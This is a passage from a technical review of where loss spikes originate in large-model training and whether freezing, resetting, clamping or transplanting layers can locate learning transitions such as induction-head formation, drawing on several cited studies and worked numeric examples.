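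The layer suspected of starting the loss spikes had the largest gradient in GLM-130B, but the suspected layers in the 546-billion-parameter model had the smallest. Comparing a layer's gradient with its earlier values is therefore more informative than ranking layers at one checkpoint, as is also true for curvature.

### Adam's lagging second moment

The typical size by which Adam divides a gradient is √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients called the second moment. This average changes slowly:

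v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

Suppose a weight's gradient has been near 0.01 for a long time and suddenly becomes 1. With β₂ = 0.999, √v rises only to about 0.033, so the gradient divided by √v is 30 instead of about 1. With β₂ = 0.95, the ratio is 4.5. Momentum makes the first step smaller, but the weight can still move much too far before v adjusts to the larger gradient.

*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) measures this lag separately for each weight matrix, as the square root of the average of g²/v. The value is near 1 when v is up to date. The models were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches. A patch embedding turns each patch into a vector, as a token embedding does for each token in a language model. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after this value jumped in the patch embedding. The researchers estimated a 1% probability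 of such a match by chance, and they found no similar relationship in the other transformer layers.

Lowering β₂ removed the spikes, as did dividing a matrix's learning rate by that matrix's ratio whenever the ratio exceeded 1. This is good evidence that a statistic of one layer can predict a spike, though only shortly before it happens. The result may not apply to text, because a patch embedding receives a gradient from every image, while a token's embedding receives one only when the token occurs.

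*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracks seven spikes in an eight-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on language tasks. Before each spike, the second moments of the embedding and the value weights shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step. This is almost equal to β₂, Adam's decay rate for this average, so new gradients were adding almost nothing to it. As the second moments shrink, Adam's steps grow, and the curvature that matters for its stability rises. The curvature along the gradient crossed the stability limit at all seven spikes.

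The decay only partly shows where the spikes start, because it occurred in value matrices across the attention layers and the curvature is measured for the whole network. The second moments show which weights had become vulnerable to an oversized step, but not which of those weights received one. The measure that matched all seven spikes uses the lowest curvature over three consecutive steps, including the step after the one being assessed, so it is better suited to confirming spikes than predicting them.

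Bai and colleagues also measured each layer's gradient norm around one spike in a 187-million-parameter language model. Some layers' gradients shrank before the spike, as the explanation predicts. Lowering β₂ made spikes rarer in this model. That result tests the explanation, but it can't show which layers spikes start in, because β₂ applies to all layers. The K2-Horizon models still spiked with β₂ = 0.95, so lowering β₂ doesn't always prevent spikes.

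### Attention logits

Query and key weights can grow until the attention logits are so large that the softmax puts nearly all of a head's attention on one token. The head's query and key gradients then almost vanish, as an earlier section explained. Large logits also make a head's attention sensitive to small relative changes in the logits. If two tokens have logits of 100 and 98, the first gets 88% of the attention. Lowering its logit by 3% reduces this to 27%. With logits of 1 and 0.98, the same relative change would move the attention by less than one percentage point.

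This growth shows up in the largest logit of each head and in attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention and falls when the softmax saturates. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of instability in vision transformers. Large gradients in early layers cause the first kind, and freezing the patch embedding protected against it but not against the second. A method that also limits the largest singular value of the weight matrices protected against both. These results suggest that not every spike starts in the embedding, though they don't show which head or layer the second kind starts in.

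Numerical limits alone can turn logit growth into a failure. *GLM-130B* reports that attention scores outgrew the model's 16-bit format, which can't represent numbers above 65,504.

The usual remedy is QK normalization, the rescaling of queries and keys described earlier. For heads with 128 dimensions and learned gains of 1, it keeps every logit at or below √128, about 11.3. Wortsman and colleagues recommended QK normalization after reproducing the instability in small models by raising the learning rate. The developers of Kimi K2, a large language model from 2025, instead shrink a head's query and key weights when its largest logit exceeds a set limit. This helps locate a spike because it leaves a record of which heads exceeded the limit and when.

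Loss spikes can occur without logit growth in attention. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) used QK normalization in all their runs, and the loss still spiked.

### The output layer

These researchers studied slow failures that they call time-bomb spikes. A run looks healthy for most of training, then the loss rises and doesn't recover. The failure develops in four steps:

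1. The gradients of a token's output weights depend on its predicted probability minus its label. Both sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so the gradients sum to zero and plain gradient descent leaves the average output embedding unchanged.
2. Adam divides by a different typical size for each token. Gradients of 0.02, 0.08 and −0.10 sum to zero, but divided by 0.01, 0.08 and 0.10 they become 2, 1 and −1, which sum to 2.
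3. The average output embedding therefore drifts, which shifts all logits by a common amount. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits.
4. Computers round. BF16, the 16-bit format common in training, can represent only multiples of 4 near 1,000. Logits of 1 and 0 give probabilities of 73% and 27%. If both shift up by 1,000, they both round to 1,000 and the probabilities become equal.

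Chen and colleagues recalculated the logits in 32-bit precision from the same final vectors and measured how far the 16-bit logits differed from these. This rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

They then changed only the output layer's precision in models with 28 million parameters. Models that both stored this layer's weights and calculated its output in 16 bits failed first. Those that stored the weights in 32 bits but calculated in 16 bits failed later. All five runs with 32-bit calculation stayed stable, even though their logits also grew.

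Three other remedies prevented the failure and kept the rounding error small. The first, z-loss, adds the penalty λ(log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. With the usual λ = 0.0001, a shift that raises log Z from 0 to 100 adds 1 nat to the loss. The second subtracts the average output embedding from every output embedding after each step. The third uses SGD with momentum for the output layer only, which preserves the zero sum. Subtracting the average wouldn't change the predictions in exact arithmetic, so its success strongly supports the rounding explanation.

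This is the clearest localization of a spike because the interventions act on one layer and one stated mechanism. However, the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the researchers raised the learning rates to cause spikes. They caution that spikes in larger models under normal settings may differ.

Their results on fast spikes show that output-layer measurements can also be misleading about where a spike begins. The average output logit swung sharply during these spikes, but in five matched pairs of runs, adding learned scale factors to the normalization layers largely removed both the spikes and the swings. Because this change affects every layer, it doesn't show where the spikes began.

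The fast spikes were also sensitive to the text. At the peak of one spike, the worst prediction had a loss of 610 nats, and replacing the last word of its context with a comma lowered the loss to 12.7 nats. Skipping the high-loss batches and restoring an earlier optimizer state only postponed the instability. A particular batch may therefore trigger a spike, but only if the weights or the optimizer state are already vulnerable.

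### Would layer-by-layer norms give better warning?

The K2 Team tested whether the gradient norm of the whole 375-billion-parameter model predicted its loss spikes. The norm was predictive only in the last ten steps before a spike. In phase 1, a norm one standard deviation higher during those steps meant 1.9 times the usual odds of a spike. In phase 2, the factor was 1.8. Elevation 11 to 100 steps before a spike added no measurable predictive power. The team suspects that even the elevation in the last ten steps may be part of the spike itself.

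An increase of this size has little practical value. The final history of phase 1 averages one spike per 2,530 steps, so multiplying the odds by 1.9 raises the chance of a spike at any given step to about one in 1,330.

The GLM-130B developers called the gradient norm an informative indicator, but they too saw it jump only a few steps ahead. In *K2-V2*, jumps in the gradient norm were concentrated in the same part of the run as loss spikes. That comparison covers the whole run, so it doesn't show whether the gradient norm or the loss jumped first in a given spike.

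Loss spikes in smaller models can come with more warning. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) tests warning rules on 23 "slingshot" spikes in a transformer. Models recover from this kind of spike, which researchers have seen mainly in small models on synthetic tasks. A rule based on the minimum gradient norm gave advance warning of 22 spikes, with about two false alarms per 10,000 updates. A rule based on the minimum loss caught all 23, so the gradient norm wasn't necessary.

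Gradient norms for each layer could plausibly do better in large models, because the norm of the whole model can hide a change in a layer whose norm is small. If the whole model's norm is 0.5 and the first layer's is 0.001, a hundredfold increase in the first layer's norm raises the total by only 2%. In the 546-billion-parameter model, the early layers' norms rose while most others fell, and a total would obscure these opposite changes.

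There is also evidence against relying on gradient norms, even when they are measured layer by layer. *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) compares gradient norms with update ratios, the size of a matrix's change divided by the size of the matrix, in language models with 13 billion parameters. Only the update ratios changed drastically in scale between before and after a spike. They fell in several layers after the spike, so the change could be a result of the spike rather than a warning of it.

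The vision result on the patch embedding is the best support for per-layer warnings. None of the language-model studies described here compares such warnings with the whole model's norm on the same spikes. That comparison would also need to count false alarms, because when 400 matrices are logged, any of them could jump by chance at each step.

### Where a spike begins and where it is largest

*An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) found that gradient spikes appeared first in the patch embedding and tens of steps later in the last layers. Freezing the patch embedding made training more stable, but the researchers doubted that this layer was the underlying cause, because training could still become unstable at high learning rates. The layer where a spike first appears may only be the one most sensitive to a problem that affects all layers.

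To find the first layer, we can apply the K2 Team's spike score to each layer's gradient norm, comparing it with that layer's own recent values. In this made-up example, a score above 5 counts as a jump:

| Step | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 20 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 102 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 103 | 12 | 15 | 40 | 6 |

The spike is largest in layer 20 but appears first in the embedding, so someone who logged only step 103 would wrongly conclude that it started in layer 20. Half of the phase 1 episodes counted above lasted at most four steps, so the log has to cover every step.

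Even if every layer's gradient is logged, the first one to jump may not be in the layer where the spike started. An oversized update in layer 20 could make the embedding's gradient jump first, because the backward signal passes through layer 20 on its way to the embedding. For each matrix, the log should also contain the size of the update and the ratio of squared gradients to second moments. The largest attention logit in each head and the average output logit would cover the other two places where spikes can start. For a model with 60 layers and seven matrices per layer, each matrix statistic adds only 420 numbers per step.

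Some spikes also recur when training is rerun, so researchers can examine them more closely afterwards. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The team resumed training ten times from step 199,500. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. The spikes stopped recurring only when the team went back to step 196,000.

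Because this spike is so repeatable, researchers could save the weights just before it and apply the next update to one layer at a time. If updating only the embedding raises the loss, the spike starts in the embedding, even if another layer later has the largest gradient. If no single layer's update raises the loss but all of them together do, the spike comes from the interaction between layers.

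## Does freezing or resetting a layer confirm that a transition happens there?

Freezing or resetting a layer only partly confirms that a transition happens there. If freezing a layer delays a transition, the transition probably depended on something that layer was about to learn. But other layers may be just as necessary, and freezing a layer can also slow training for unrelated reasons. Resetting or transplanting a layer after training tests something else and can point to a different layer.

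### What each intervention can prove

| Intervention | What researchers do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | stop a layer's weights from changing for part of training | whether training needed changes in this layer at that time |
| Resetting | return one layer of a finished network to an earlier checkpoint | whether the finished network relies on what the layer learned since then |
| Reinitializing | give one layer of a finished network random weights | whether the finished network relies on anything the layer learned |
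| Transplanting | copy a layer from one network into another | whether the layer brings the ability with it |
| Clamping | hold a head's activity at chosen values throughout training | how the rest of the network learns when this part is already in place |

Freezing and clamping show which parts of the network are needed during training, while the other three methods show which parts are needed once training is finished. These can differ, as in the network Singh and colleagues studied, where training could succeed without the induction head that the finished network relied on most.

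None of these tests has to single out one layer. In the two-weight example, L = ½(1 − ab)², each test gives the same result for a and b. If both weights start at 0.1, gradient descent with very small steps brings the output ab to ½ after about 2.3 units of time. Freezing either weight at 0.1 raises this time to 68, and clamping either weight at 1 lowers it to 0.6. Resetting either weight to 0.1 after training raises the loss from 0 to 0.41.

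Transplanting can even make a necessary layer look useless. A second network that learned a = b = −1 computes the same output as one that learned a = b = 1. Copying a from the second network into the first gives an output of −1 and a loss of 2, about four times the loss before training.

### Resetting layers of a finished network

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) introduced the reset and reinitialization tests in image classifiers in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* They called a layer "ambient" if the finished network still worked after they returned that layer to its starting weights, and "critical" if it didn't. In a small, fully connected network for handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. But giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The other layers had evidently adapted to each layer's particular starting weights.

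The distance a layer's weights had moved did not obviously predict whether resetting that layer mattered. Finding the layer that changes most may therefore not locate the one the network relies on.

Zhang and colleagues also compared resetting layers with freezing or removing them before training. The table gives error rates on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, for networks with 50 and 152 layers. The resets apply to one block of layers at a time, while freezing and removal apply to most blocks at once.

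| Network | Unchanged | One block reset after training, average | Blocks frozen throughout training | Blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet152 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

In ResNet50, frozen random blocks performed worse than no blocks at all. A frozen layer still affects training because it keeps adding its output to the network, and the other layers have to compensate for it.

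Resetting layers one at a time can also make them look less important than they are. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the ambient blocks of a 152-layer network together, the network performed badly, although resetting a different selection of about half the layers did much less damage.

We could adapt the test to transitions by resetting one head to its weights at each saved checkpoint and finding when the reset no longer hurts performance. This would show when the head reached a state the finished network can use, but not whether the head caused the transition. Barez and colleagues note the same limit for removing induction heads from a finished model.

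### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

Singh and colleagues trained their network while holding parts of its computation at ideal values. The network had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. They divided the induction circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token forward.
3. The induction head reads the right information for its queries, keys and values.
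4. It matches the query to a key.
5. It copies the label it attends to into the prediction.

Clamping step 1 only requires fixing one head's attention on the previous token, but clamping the whole first-layer computation is harder. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", Singh and colleagues gave the second layer "A A 0 B A", which is what perfect previous-token heads would pass on, and saved the resulting attention pattern. They then ran the second layer on the original sequence with the saved pattern.

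| What they clamped | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | a plateau, then a drop in loss lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One head's attention to the previous token | almost the same |
| The whole first-layer computation | a plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | a short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer computation and copying | a nearly exponential fall |
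| The first-layer computation and matching | a smooth exponential fall |

They concluded that three parts interact to produce the transition: the first-layer computation, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of labels. The model learned copying smoothly, and matching almost smoothly, when the other two parts were in place. The plateau and sudden drop came from learning several parts at once, as in the three-weight example. This is strong evidence against placing the transition in one layer, and the main results held across five random starts. However, clamping the first layer makes the task easier because it separates information that the real residual stream mixes together.

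The part that was slowest to learn depended on the data. Matching took longer to learn with more kinds of item but not with more labels, while copying took much longer with more labels but not with more kinds of item. Different weights can therefore delay the same transition in different training runs.

Singh and colleagues learned more by intervening during training than by making the same correction to saved checkpoints. When they gave each checkpoint of an ordinary run a perfect attention pattern, copying still appeared to develop abruptly. Clamping that pattern from the start of training showed that copying develops smoothly when it is learned by itself.

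### Redundant heads and clamps that go too far

The second-layer heads contributed additively: when Singh and colleagues switched them on one by one in the trained network, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell each time. Training with only the strongest head and one other nearly reproduced the full network's loss curve. The first layer was also redundant. It had three previous-token heads, two of which fed more than one induction head. Removing one of the three had a strong effect, while the other two seemed unimportant until the researchers tested them without the rest.

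Freezing one such head may therefore cause no delay, even if heads of its kind produce the transition. Freezing the whole layer, however, could cause a delay by disrupting what the other heads do. The five other first-layer heads mostly helped with copying, and removing them while preserving the second layer's attention patterns cut accuracy to 34%. When Singh and colleagues forced all eight heads to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower, probably because this blocked copying.

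Clamping can also lead the network to a different solution. When the researchers fixed one induction head's attention on the wrong label, the network learned quickly by subtracting that label from the prediction. It didn't develop this mechanism in ordinary training with more than two labels.

### Making the circuit easier to build

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture instead of holding a head's activity fixed. For each head, they replaced the key at position j with

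σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁,

where α is a trainable number and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. As the first section described, this removes the need for a previous-token head, which let one-layer models go through the transition and made it earlier in deeper ones.

This shows that the transition had been delayed because the link between layers was slow to form. It is compatible with the result of Singh and colleagues, who fixed one head's attention on the previous token and saw almost no effect, because their network still had to learn to copy that token forward and to read it in the second layer. The altered keys supply all of this at once, so they resemble the clamp on the whole first-layer computation, which did shorten the transition.

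The one-layer result also shows that the location depends on the architecture, since the same ability can form in one layer or across two. Olsson and colleagues consider this evidence weak for large models, where other mechanisms may also help the model use context.

### Freezing a layer early in training

Billa froze each layer of a two-layer transformer with 405,000 parameters for the first 1,000 steps. The table gives the step at which the model acquired each task, based on the 50% accuracy threshold described earlier.

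| Task | Nothing frozen | Output layer frozen | Input layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 19,500 | 33,500 | 11,500 |
| Modular arithmetic | 16,000 | 16,500 | 18,500 |
| Two-digit multiplication | never | 84,000 | never |

Billa concludes that the freezing experiment gives no reliable causal evidence. With one random seed, freezing the output layer delayed learning of addition by 14,000 steps, and freezing the input layer sped it up by 8,000, which seems to show that addition depends on early learning in the output layer. With another seed, both freezes delayed it. A six-layer model showed no consistent difference between layers.

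The numbers support that conclusion. Modular arithmetic showed the opposite pattern, where freezing the input layer caused a longer delay. In the main results, an unfrozen model of the same size learned three-digit addition at step 7,500. That is 12,000 steps earlier than the other unfrozen run, a gap almost as large as the reported delay. The delay is also 14 times as long as the freeze, so lost training time in one layer can't fully explain it.

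The timing of the freeze also limits the test. The freeze coincided with the learning-rate warm-up and ended thousands of steps before the model learned addition. Even a consistent delay would have shown that early training affects when the model learns addition, not that the transition happens in the frozen layer.

### A benefit that needs low layers but doesn't stay in them

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) froze layers more successfully in a larger study, *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*. They adapted a 22-layer French encoder, a transformer that reads text in both directions, to medical text. They trained it to predict the next word for a while, then returned it to its usual task of filling in hidden words. This worked better than training it only to fill in hidden words.

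To choose which layers to freeze, they compared the representations produced by the two kinds of training. In layers 0 to 7, these differed 5 to 44 times as much as between two seeds of the same training. In later layers, they differed about as much as between seeds. The freezing results agreed with this comparison. Scores are average F1, a measure of accuracy, on eight medical tasks.

| Training | Layers frozen | Average F1 |
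|---|---|---|
| With next-word phase | none | 61.6 |
| With next-word phase | 0–7, during that phase | 59.3 |
| With next-word phase | 8–14, during that phase | 61.2 |
| With next-word phase | 0–7, after that phase | 61.2 |
| Hidden words only | none | 58.9 |

Freezing the low layers during the next-word phase removed most of the benefit, while freezing a similar number of middle layers removed little of it. The low layers had to change during that phase but not afterwards.

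Touchent and de la Clergerie then copied groups of layers from the better model into the one trained only on hidden words. On the task with the largest gap between the models, 7.1 points, copying the low layers lowered the score by 0.9 points. Copying the middle layers raised it by 2.5 points, or 35% of the gap, and copying the late layers lowered it by 0.4 points. The two tests therefore point to different layers. The low layers were necessary during training, but the benefit in the finished model also depended on later layers that had adapted to them.

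This is good evidence that the low layers mattered, but the nine seeds appear to come from repeating the evaluation, not the pretraining, so we can't tell how much the result would vary between training runs. The benefit was also a lasting gain in accuracy, with no abrupt transition whose timing could be identified.

### Why transplants between runs often fail

Singh and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a second layer on top of a finished first layer. The second layer learned much faster when the first layer came from a run with the same starting weights than when it came from one with different starting weights. Both first layers worked, but they wrote their results into different directions of the residual stream, so Singh and colleagues clamped activity rather than weights.

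Copying layers within one run avoids this mismatch. Some language models grow during training by duplicating blocks of layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that most of the strongest induction heads in the grown models began as copies of early induction heads. Early duplication disrupted prefix matching, but further training quickly restored it.

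Whole networks can transfer more from one run to another than single layers can. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) studied grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. Truong split the weights of small transformers into overall size and direction, combined the size from one run with the direction from another, and continued training.

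In all 40 combinations, the final solution resembled that of the run that supplied the direction. A random direction at the same angle did not have this effect. The size of the weights shifted the time of grokking by about 30% of the gap between the two runs. This shift vanished when Truong changed the size in only one group of layers, so no single layer controlled the timing in these networks.

### Other reasons for a delay, or for no delay

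The remaining confounds can affect even a carefully chosen layer.

Freezing any large layer leaves the network with fewer weights to train, which can itself delay the transition. A delay is therefore informative only if it is longer than the delay from freezing a comparable layer.

When researchers remove an attention head, other heads can take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's logit advantage by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing both groups did 1.9 times the damage expected from the heads' separate effects.

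Setting a layer's gradient to zero doesn't freeze its weights under AdamW, the version of Adam used to train most language models. Each step also subtracts ηλθ, where η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay strength and θ the weights. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that this made supposedly frozen weights drift by 4% over 8,000 iterations, enough to make the model's answers on a language test nearly random. The developers fixed this by restoring the weights after every step.

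Adam's running averages can be stale when a freeze ends. If the gradient is zero for 10,000 steps and β₂ = 0.999, the second moment falls to about 0.005% of its old value. When a steady gradient returns, the layer's updates grow to more than six times their normal size within about a dozen steps.

In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026), swapping only the second moments of paired checkpoints reversed the difference in how they responded to ten further updates. Swapping the first moments (Adam's momentum) had little effect. Momentum errors are more serious when they persist. In *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026), repeatedly skipping momentum updates did far more harm than skipping second-moment updates.

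The overall increase in loss can also be small. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports that stale averages raised a 31-million-parameter language model's perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by only 0.056, to about 24.

The same ability can form at different times and in different heads from one run to the next. If the delay caused by freezing or resetting a layer has a standard deviation of 1,000 steps across seeds, the average delay has a standard error of about 450 steps with five seeds and about 220 with 20. A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence for a delay of 500 steps.

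### A sound test

A test of a proposed location could go as follows:

1. Train without intervention and date the transition by behaviour, such as the prefix-matching score. Compute the curvature or gradient statistic for every block, correct it for scale, and let a rule fixed in advance choose the block.
2. Return to a checkpoint from shortly before the transition, and continue with the same data in the same order.
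3. Run separate continuations that freeze nothing, the chosen block, or one of several control blocks. Each control should match the chosen block in type, size, depth and how far its weights move in the unfrozen run.
4. Restore the frozen weights after every step, and treat the optimizer state in the same way for all blocks.
5. Measure how many steps later the behaviour reaches a fixed threshold.
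6. Repeat this with many seeds, choosing the block anew for each one, and with freezes well before and after the transition.

If freezing the chosen block for 500 steps delays the transition by about 500 steps, while freezing a control delays it by 50, then the transition needed changes in the chosen block at that time. A delay of several thousand steps would suggest that the freeze did some other damage.

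More than one block can pass the freezing test. In an induction circuit, freezing either a previous-token head or an induction head could delay the transition if no other head can replace it. If the heads are redundant, freezing each one separately may have little effect, while freezing them together causes a long delay. The test should therefore freeze blocks in groups as well as individually.

The reverse experiment is to train only the proposed location and freeze everything else. Muşat and colleagues did something similar. They let only three parameters change and the induction head still formed, but those parameters were in three different matrices.

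### Has anyone run it?

No published study appears to have run this full test on a location chosen by curvature or gradients. Singh and colleagues chose parts by their function, while Billa and the encoder study relied on representations. The head-level curvature studies checked their results by removing heads from checkpoints rather than freezing them during training.

*An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* tried part of the test on loss spikes by freezing the patch embedding, where gradient spikes had appeared first. But that experiment was about training stability, not how an ability forms.

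The closest work on induction heads intervenes on the training data. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, chose a head by its prefix-matching score. They then estimated how much each training text z helped the head form:

influence = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f.

Here f measures how well the head performs its function, and both gradients and the approximate Hessian H cover only that head's weights. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, leaving out the most influential texts (at most 10% of the total) delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating those texts made the heads form sooner, and random texts had little effect.

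Gradients and curvature from a single head therefore predicted the effect of an intervention during training. But they were used to select texts, not a layer, and texts selected for one induction head also affected the others. Chen and colleagues note that their method leaves out indirect effects through earlier heads, such as the previous-token head that an induction head depends on.
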